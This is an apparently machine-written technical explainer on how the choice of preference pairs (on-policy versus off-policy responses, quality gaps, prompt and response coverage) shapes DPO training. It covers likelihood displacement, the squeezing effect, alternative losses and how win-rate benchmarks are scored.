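# Choosing preference pairs for direct preference optimisation: whose responses, how large a gap, and which prompts

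## What does direct preference optimisation learn from a pair of responses?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers as people prefer. RLHF first trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then uses its scores to train the language model with reinforcement learning. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the pairs with one loss function.

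Basic DPO generates no new text during training, so the outcome depends heavily on which pairs the developer chooses. Researchers have studied how closely the responses match what the model would write itself, how clearly one response beats the other, and how much the prompts cover of what users ask for. The common advice is to sample responses from the current model, drop pairs that are nearly tied and widen the range of prompts, but recent experiments contradict parts of it. Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

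### From imitation to comparison

Before DPO, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate example responses. The language model being trained, called the *policy*, assigns each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (word fragments). SFT minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over a set of good responses, which makes those responses more probable. SFT gives the model no information about bad responses, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one.

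To create a preference label, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks one as the *chosen* response, $y_w$, and the other as the *rejected* response, $y_l$. Annotators disagree more often when the responses are similar in quality. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries, the raters agreed with one another 65% of the time on two closely matched systems and 87% of the time when one system was clearly worse.

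The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, puts this pattern into a formula. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of response A beating response B is the sigmoid of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot show how good a response is in absolute terms.

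### The objective behind DPO

RLHF looks for a policy that earns high reward without moving far from where it started. In symbols, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen model that is usually the SFT checkpoint. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy could end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

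This problem has an exact solution, and Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on post-training, derives it step by step. He folds the penalty into the average, so that the task becomes minimising the expected value of $\log\big(\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big)$. Dividing the denominator by its own sum over all responses, $Z(x)$, makes it a proper probability distribution. The whole expression is then a KL divergence plus a constant, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum only where the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

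$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy is the reference model with every response's probability reweighted according to its reward. If one response's reward is one point higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7 when beta is 1, and by about 22,000 when beta is 0.1.

The formula can't be used directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute. Rafailov and colleagues solved for the reward instead, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel and the result depends only on the two language models, $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with no separate reward model.

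### The loss and its gradient

Putting the trainable policy in place of the ideal one, and asking it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response, which is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $\rho_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. Beta times a response's log-ratio is its *implicit reward*, which is positive if training has made the response more probable than under the reference model and negative if less probable. The *implicit margin*, $m$, is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The loss no longer has an explicit KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the constraint remains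 only through the reference model in the ratios.

The margin is beta times the difference between the two log-ratios, so a margin of 2 requires a difference of 2 if beta is 1 and 20 if beta is 0.1. A small beta therefore lets the policy change much more. Lambert warns that the policy can then over-optimise, while a large beta leaves it barely changed. He adds that the dataset and beta together determine how far DPO moves the policy, whereas online reinforcement learning keeps correcting the policy using newly sampled responses. Rafailov and colleagues tried beta values from 0.05 to 5 in their most controlled task, generating positive film reviews.

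The gradient shows what one training step does with a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights this update. It equals 0.5 at the start of training, falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, and approaches 1 for pairs that the policy ranks firmly the wrong way round. Training therefore increasingly focuses on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong, including mislabelled ones. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the language model could degenerate.

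### A worked example

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected response −55. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the implicit margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. The initial gap of 5 in favour of the chosen response doesn't affect the loss, because DPO measures only changes from the reference model.

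Suppose that training takes the chosen response to −60 and the rejected one to −85. The log-ratios are −10 and −30, their difference is 20, and the implicit margin is 2. The loss has fallen to 0.127. By DPO's own measure this is a success, yet the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the response it was supposed to learn from. Other outcomes give exactly the same loss:

| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Implicit margin | Loss |
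|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −55 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | −60 | −85 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Only the rejected response falls | −50 | −75 | 2 | 0.127 |
| The two move apart | −40 | −65 | 2 | 0.127 |

The loss depends only on the difference, so it does not distinguish between the last three rows. The model and the pairs determine which of them a real run produces.

Real training runs produce the pattern in the second row. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on a public set of human-labelled dialogues. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, so the gap between them widened by 14.45 before multiplying by beta. Lambert also shows the chosen response becoming gradually less likely in a run with the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model. Researchers call this drop in the chosen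 response's probability likelihood displacement, and it is one of the main reasons the origin of the responses matters.

### Match, gap and coverage

A preference pair is *on-policy* if the model in training, or a recent checkpoint of it, wrote both responses. The pair is *off-policy* if either response came from anywhere else, such as a stronger model, a human writer or an old public dataset. These two labels simplify a matter of degree, *distribution match*, which is how probable the responses are under the model in training. An off-policy response from a closely related model may match well, and a response that the model itself wrote matches less as training moves the model away from the checkpoint that wrote it.

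Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO with on-policy data as the standard case, in which the reference model generates both responses and people then label them. But for two of their three tasks, they used responses from other models. The summarisation pairs came from a similarly trained model, and the dialogue pairs came from one they could not identify. To reduce the mismatch between the dialogue data and the reference model, they fine-tuned a base model on the chosen responses and used the result as the reference model.

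The *quality gap* is the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected response, as scored by people, a judge model or a reward model. It can easily be confused with the implicit margin, which training logs often label "reward margin". The quality gap exists before training and does not depend on the policy. The implicit margin starts at zero for every pair, so a pair whose rejected response is slightly worse starts training with the same loss and weight as a pair whose rejected response is nonsense. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a larger gap would mean that annotators prefer the chosen response more often. A dataset with a single label per pair doesn't record how often they prefer it, so a developer who wants the size of the gap to affect training has to account for it when selecting pairs.

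Coverage also has two meanings, one of which is *response coverage*, or how far the sampled responses include those that a well-trained model should give. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that if the process that generates the pairs can never produce a certain excellent response, a step of DPO leaves that response's probability unchanged. This isn't strictly true of a neural network, where all responses share the same weights and an update on one changes the probabilities of others. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, unrelated responses lost 27.55 units of log-probability. But DPO still has no direct signal for raising the probability of a good response that never appears in the pairs, so any change in that probability is a side effect of training on other responses.

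*Prompt coverage* is how well the prompts represent the range of things that users ask for. A dataset can cover responses well and prompts badly, for instance with dozens of varied answers to each of a few hundred coding questions. Rafailov and colleagues ran an early test of DPO on prompts unlike those in training. GPT-4 preferred their summariser's output to the reference summary about 61% of the time on Reddit posts, the kind of text it had trained on, and 36% of the time on news articles. The reference summaries also differed, so the change of prompts does not explain the whole drop. DPO still beat the reinforcement-learning baseline, which scored 26% on the news articles.

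### What counts as reliable training

Since the loss can fall in such different ways, a good loss curve is weak evidence that training worked. Training on a set of pairs is *reliable* if, across random seeds and run lengths, responses to new prompts improve as the loss falls and the model does not collapse. A model collapses if its output degenerates into repetition or nonsense, or if sensible responses in general become less probable.

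The implicit margin is no better a guide than the loss, because the loss is a function of the margin. Mouiche and Bahi compared ordinary DPO with a modified loss whose effect weakens once a rejected response has become very improbable. The modified loss widened the raw gap between chosen and rejected responses by 8.48 units, compared with 14.45 for DPO, but the chosen responses gained 1.17 units, whereas they lost 11.90 under DPO. Run length also matters, because a model can be at its best before training ends. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline late in their dialogue run and left open whether it was over-optimisation.

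### How studies score the result

Many experiments on preference data report the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 fixed instructions. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also judges the answers. For each instruction, it compares the two answers, presented in random order, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means parity with the baseline.

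Raw win rates reward long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model itself to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\big(\text{model term} + \text{length term} + \text{instruction term}\big)$$

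The first term captures how good the model is overall, the second how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and the third how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero and averaging again estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. After this correction, the same manipulation moved the baseline only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the p-value was 0.07, so the improvement could still be chance. The correction substantially lowered the scores of some preference-trained models. One open model trained with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while an early GPT-4 with short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

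Length-controlled win rates still depend somewhat on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) took a single DPO-trained 8-billion-parameter model, varied only the requested length, and got length-controlled win rates from 23% to 29%. The correction also needs both longer and shorter answers from a model to estimate the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) suspects that this condition was not met for one of its own models, whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average. A lead of two or three points for one dataset over another is therefore weak evidence that the first is better, unless the answer lengths are similar.

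Factors other than length can also sway a judge model. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a strong DPO-trained model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark similar to AlpacaEval. Changing one important fact in every answer cut the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone without changing the facts cut it by 96%. They did not test AlpacaEval this way, but it also relies on a model's overall verdict and probably shares the weakness. AlpacaEval's instructions are fairly simple and all in English, so a gain on it is little evidence of better factual accuracy, safety or mathematics.

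The choice of judge also changes the win rate. Dubois and colleagues scored Mistral Large with three judges and got 32.7% from GPT-4 Turbo, 28.2% from Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% from Mistral Large itself, although all three judges ranked the five tested models in the same order. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the shutdown date of the GPT-4 Turbo version that AlpacaEval 2 uses as its judge as 26 March 2026 in one table and 23 October 2026 in another. New experiments will need a different judge, and their win rates will not be comparable with those in papers from 2024 and 2025.

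## What can go wrong when the responses come from a different model?

Many developers train on responses from other models because public preference datasets are free and a stronger model can often write better answers than the policy. These responses carry the other model's style, and many of them are very improbable under the policy. DPO can fail on such data for two reasons. Its loss depends on only two responses per prompt, and the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, has to take probability from some responses to give it to others. Using on-policy pairs doesn't avoid every failure, since in one well-documented safety case the model had written all the responses itself.

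### Probability can go to responses outside the pairs

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a small example. A prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The dataset contains a single pair, in which the first response is chosen and the second rejected. If the policy gives these two responses the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the equal reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss becomes

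$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b$ is zero, however small $a$ is, as long as it is positive.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Third response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Intended policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another minimum | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The policy in the last row gives the third response a probability of 90%, although nobody compared that response with another. The RLHF objective rules this policy out, because its KL penalty becomes infinite if the policy produces something that the reference model never would. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that any policy RLHF can find from a set of pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has additional minima that RLHF excludes.

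The example shows an outcome that the DPO objective allows, but gradient descent may not reach it. Suppose that each response has its own independent score. A DPO step then raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the third score unchanged. Starting from the reference model in the table, the third response stays at zero. But it can gain probability if the rejected response starts out more probable than the chosen one. If the chosen, rejected and third responses start with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, raising the chosen score by one unit and lowering the rejected score by one unit changes the probabilities to about 0.34, 0.28 and 0.38. The third response gains because the rejected response loses more probability than the chosen one gains.

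A neural network uses the same weights to score every response, so training on some responses can also change the probabilities of others. Xu and colleagues trained a small network on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using pairs that covered only some of the combinations. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. They also trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. The reward model for PPO also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO samples from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to those samples, and the final policy gave the overrated responses low probability.

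DPO's loss is derived from an objective with the same KL penalty, but the penalty doesn't help here. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They prove that the loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If $t$ is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's, the KL penalty adds up $t \log t$ over responses, weighted by their reference probabilities. The function $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If the penalty covers only the two responses in a pair, both can drop to 37% of their reference probability, which all responses couldn't do at once because their probabilities must sum to one. They also show that the best policy under the weaker objective cuts every recorded response to 37% or less of its reference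 probability, provided that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. That condition nearly always holds, since the data usually contain only two responses per prompt out of a practically endless number.

### When training makes the chosen response rarer

This drop in the probability of the recorded responses is the likelihood displacement that appears in real training runs. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, such as paraphrases of the chosen response. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this case "benign" and displacement towards much worse answers "catastrophic".

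Razin and colleagues produced catastrophic displacement in a very simple setting. They asked three open models, with 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters, to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. After a round of SFT on the chosen word, the researchers ran DPO on a single prompt. When the chosen word was "No" and the rejected word "Never", the probability of "No" in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. These figures are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to long responses, conflicting examples, limited model capacity or the SFT stage. Training on one prompt with one-word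 answers makes the first three explanations unlikely, and the effect also appeared without SFT.

The cause is how a language model scores words. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and each word in the vocabulary has its own vector. A word's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden state. To train the model to prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Much of what the two vectors share cancels, including much of the negative meaning. The score then rises for any word whose vector points in the remaining direction.

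Suppose, in a one-dimensional example, that the rejected word "Never" sits at −3 on a line, the chosen word "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2, and that a word's score changes by its position times the change in the hidden state. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so DPO increases the hidden state. An increase of 0.5 raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers "No" by 1 and "Never" by 1.5. If the probabilities started at 0.60 for "No", 0.30 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", they become 0.39, 0.12 and 0.49. The loss has fallen, because "No" was twice as probable as "Never" and is now more than three times as probable, but the model's most likely answer is now "Yes". Real training also adjusts the word vectors, which pushes the chosen word's probability back up. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state stayed fixed, the chosen word could never lose probability in this one-pair setting.

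For longer responses, the hidden states after each word matter as well. Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar the two responses in a pair look to the model, the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES):

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\; \sum_k h^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^w_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ are the hidden states from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen and the rejected response. The first term is large if the two sums point the same way, and the second subtracts the chosen response's similarity to itself. To simplify, the derivation treats hidden states as freely adjustable and replaces a set of coefficients, which were mostly positive in practice, with ones.

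The CHES score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-labelled responses, by this score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking and trained on each subset separately. Chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of the final hidden states, did not predict the losses.

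### How training on refusals made refusals rarer

Razin and colleagues then tested a realistic safety task with on-policy data. Two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. The models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals.

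On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on unseen prompts were similar. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result. It resembles the "No" and "Never" experiment, in that the model learned to prefer one refusal to another, but both lost probability, and some of it went to harmful answers. The same analysis shows that displacement gets worse when one prompt's chosen response is another prompt's rejected response, which could easily happen with stock refusal phrases.

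Razin and colleagues compared several fixes. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the chosen response's probability, to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. When they trained on off-policy pairs, which were human-labelled responses from various other models, the chosen responses became more probable and the refusal rate did not collapse.

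This result counts against always sampling from the current model. Two samples from a model that already behaves well tend to resemble each other, and pairs of similar responses cause the most displacement. But the evidence comes from two fairly small models and one narrow task. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement there is mostly benign.

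### The squeezing effect

Improbable rejected responses cause a different problem, which *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls the *squeezing effect*. When training lowers the probability of a response that is already improbable, most of the freed probability goes to the output that was already most likely, and other plausible responses lose probability too.

The effect comes from the gradient of the softmax. A step of size one that lowers the log-probability of a token reduces that token's score by one minus its probability. It also raises the score of every other token by that token's own probability. Suppose that the next token has three options with probabilities 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, and that training pushes down the third. The first token's score rises by 0.90, the second's by only 0.099, and the third's falls by 0.999. The table gives the resulting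 probabilities, along with those for pushing down either of the other tokens:

| Token pushed down | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Third | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.0002 |
| Second | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0004 |
| First | 0.881 | 0.118 | 0.0011 |

Pushing down the third token frees less than 0.001 of probability, but the second token loses more than half of its probability. Pushing down the second token has a similar effect. Only a push on the most probable token spreads probability to the alternatives, and a model sampling from this distribution picks that token nine times out of ten. On-policy rejected responses therefore consist mostly of tokens that are fairly safe to push down, while a response from another model may contain many that aren't. Real steps are far smaller than one unit, but training takes thousands of them, and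 the push on an improbable token doesn't weaken as its probability approaches zero.

DPO also pushes up the chosen response, and where the two responses share a beginning, the updates cancel. For example, in the answers "The capital is Canberra, which…" and "The capital is Sydney, which…", the model predicts "The capital is" from identical text, so the upward and downward updates to those words cancel. At the next word, the score of "Canberra" rises and that of "Sydney" falls, while the changes to all other words' scores cancel because both updates start from the same probabilities. After that, the preceding text differs, so the updates no longer cancel directly. Squeezing therefore arises after the responses diverge, and pairs from unrelated models often diverge at the first word.

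Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on existing preference datasets. During DPO, the probabilities of the chosen response, the rejected response and paraphrases of both all declined. To find out where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, faster than SFT raised the log-probability of the responses it trained on. A model that concentrates so much probability on its most likely tokens tends to repeat phrases. Longer SFT before DPO made the probabilities of the other responses decline more steeply, as the theory predicts, because SFT had already concentrated the probabilities.

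They did not track on-policy runs, where the responses change from round to round, so their explanation of why on-policy pairs work better is a prediction from the softmax gradient rather than a measurement.

The weight in the DPO gradient does little to prevent squeezing, because it depends on the implicit margin and not on how improbable the rejected response is. For models that process both images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing to "easy negatives" (rejected responses that the model already ranks low) and argues that the weight often doesn't reduce their gradients enough.

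Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. Before DPO, the resulting model did slightly worse than one given ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude 3 as the judge. The remedy did less well in Mouiche and Bahi's experiment on Pythia-410M, where the chosen responses lost about as much probability with it as without it.

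When a developer chooses pairs, avoiding squeezing can conflict with avoiding displacement. Training on a pair risks squeezing if the policy would never write the rejected response, and displacement if that response closely resembles the chosen one. The safest pairs would contain two clearly different responses that are both reasonably probable under the policy.

### Do gradients vanish for improbable chosen responses?

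Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a different case against off-policy data in *P2-DPO*, where they train models that describe images. They argue that DPO cannot learn from a chosen response that the reference model would never write. As the reference model's probability of writing the response approaches zero, the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's goes to infinity, and so does the implicit reward. The gradient weight then goes to zero, so the pair has no effect.

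This argument depends on the policy's probability staying fixed while the reference model's shrinks, but the policy starts training as a copy of the reference model. A chosen response with a log-probability of −500 therefore starts with a log-ratio of zero and the same weight as one at −50. The rest of the gradient isn't small either, because training changes the scores of improbable tokens the most. Zhang and colleagues add that the KL penalty confines the policy to responses that the reference model can produce. That is true of the RLHF objective, but the three-response example shows that the DPO loss doesn't enforce it. A softmax also never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the reference model can produce any response.

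A weaker version of the claim does hold. Suppose beta is 0.1 and only the chosen response's log-probability changes. When it has risen by 40, the implicit margin is 4 and the weight has dropped to 0.02, so learning from the pair has nearly stopped. A response that started at −50 is now at −10 and may sometimes appear in the model's output, but one that started at −500 is only at −460, and the model will still never write it. In practice, part of the margin usually comes from a fall in the rejected response's log-probability, so the chosen response gains even less. DPO can therefore learn from very improbable chosen responses, but learning nearly stops long before the model would produce them. This is not evidence against the training method in *P2-DPO*, where the model generates its own pairs, since on-policy data may help for other reasons.

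### Changes to the loss

Several researchers have tried to prevent these failures by changing the loss and keeping the pairs. Mouiche and Bahi compared some of these changes on the Pythia model with 5,000 human-labelled pairs. IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, Cal-DPO ties the implicit rewards to a target value, and DPO-Shift reduces the weight of all rejected responses on a common schedule. Their own modified loss, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor that falls towards zero when the average probability of its tokens drops below about 0.10. It therefore stops pushing only where squeezing is likely. The table shows changes in log-probability over training:

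| Method | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Gate-DPO also reduced squeezing in three other models with up to 7 billion parameters, but its threshold needs tuning. When Mouiche and Bahi combined it with SFT on both responses and lowered the threshold to 0.03, the gate hardly activated on the Pythia model and the chosen responses still lost 5.42 units. Even in the successful runs, Gate-DPO mainly prevented damage, since a gain of 1.17 units makes a response about three times as probable, which changes little if the policy would almost never write it.

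Pipano and colleagues replace the function $t \log t$ in the penalty with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest when the policy and the reference model agree. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, divides each response's log-ratio by the ratio $t$ itself, so a fall in the chosen response's probability raises the loss more than it does in DPO. Because $(\log t)/t$ peaks when $t$ is about 2.7, raising the chosen response's probability beyond that point also increases the loss. SquaredPO can thus protect good responses that the model already produces but does little to encourage new ones. When Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and held up better than DPO over long training. They describe its benchmark results as competitive with DPO's but don't claim that they are better.

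*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary preference losses only for pairs whose two responses have clearly different probabilities under the reference model. For the remaining pairs, its method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update. This uses pairs that a filter would discard, but requires evaluating many altered versions of the model. Length-controlled win rates improved on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Chen and colleagues claim only that their measurements of individual pairs are consistent with a reduction in displacement.

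## Why should sampling from the current model help, in theory?

Changing the loss doesn't change the dataset, so DPO can still compare only the responses in it. Sampling new pairs from the current model changes which comparisons are possible. Suppose the starting model writes a particular excellent response with probability 0.001. If a developer samples 1,000 pairs, about 2 will contain that response, because the chance that at least one of two samples is that response is $1 - 0.999^2$, or 0.2%. If one round of training raises the probability to 0.05, about 98 of the next 1,000 pairs will contain it. Getting that many from the starting model would take about 49,000 pairs. When beta is 0.1, a reward only 0.4 higher than that of the other responses is enough to produce this rise.

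The theorems on response coverage make this intuition precise, but for models much simpler than a language model.

### What happens to responses that never appear

Pan and colleagues give the most direct argument for coverage, a theorem that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a response that can never appear in the pairs. Their proof treats each response's log-ratio as a separate quantity that gradient descent can adjust freely. The loss doesn't depend on a missing response's log-ratio, so that log-ratio stays the same. But the proof doesn't renormalise the probabilities after the update or account for the weights that responses share.

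Both omissions matter. Even with an independent score for each response, the probability of a missing response depends on all the other scores. If a small step raises the chosen response's score by $\delta$ and lowers the rejected one's by $\delta$, the log-probability of every missing response changes by approximately

$$-\delta\,\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

A missing response therefore gains probability when the rejected response is more probable than the chosen one, as in the earlier three-response example, and loses probability when the rejected response is less probable. For instance, if the chosen, rejected and missing responses start at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, a full unit step takes them to about 0.83, 0.02 and 0.15. The theorem holds only if the chosen and rejected responses are equally probable.

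A simulation in *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows the same thing over a whole training run. The simulation had 500 possible responses with independent scores and random rewards, and used DPO to train on 10,000 pairs drawn from only half of them. The average probability of the responses in the other half went up, although the training pairs contained no information about how good those responses were.

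A weaker version of the theorem still holds. If each response has an independent score, a DPO step multiplies the probabilities of all responses to a prompt that are missing from the data by the same factor, so DPO cannot favour the good ones over the bad ones. It can do so only if responses share features. Song and colleagues give an example with three equally probable responses, whose feature values are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If the reward is the first feature plus ten times the second, the responses are worth 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the two weights the other way round, which would make the third response the worst, but swapping them gives the effect it describes.) Suppose the data contain only the first two responses. Annotators usually prefer the second, so DPO learns to favour the second feature. After a moderate amount of training, the probabilities might be 0.09, 0.24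 and 0.67. The second response has become less probable although annotators usually chose it, and the third, which is the best, has doubled in probability without appearing in the data.

The same mechanism moved probability from "No" to "Yes" in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but here it leads to a better answer. It helps when the features that separate the two recorded responses also separate good unseen responses from bad ones. Song and colleagues also saw this benefit in a larger simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, where the best response was missing from the data. The chosen responses lost probability on average while the best one gained, both with DPO and with reinforcement learning on a learned reward.

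Pan and colleagues use the same proof to predict that a response that does appear should gain probability if it wins more of its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards imply. All implicit margins are zero at the start of training, so the predicted win rate is 50%, and any response that wins more often should gain probability. In real training runs, chosen responses often lose probability instead, which is another sign that shared weights are too important to leave out of the analysis.

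### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues ask how much the data must cover for DPO to end up near the best policy. Their answer uses a coverage constant. The reference model has *global coverage* with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ if no policy makes any response more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as probable as the reference model does:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi, \text{ prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

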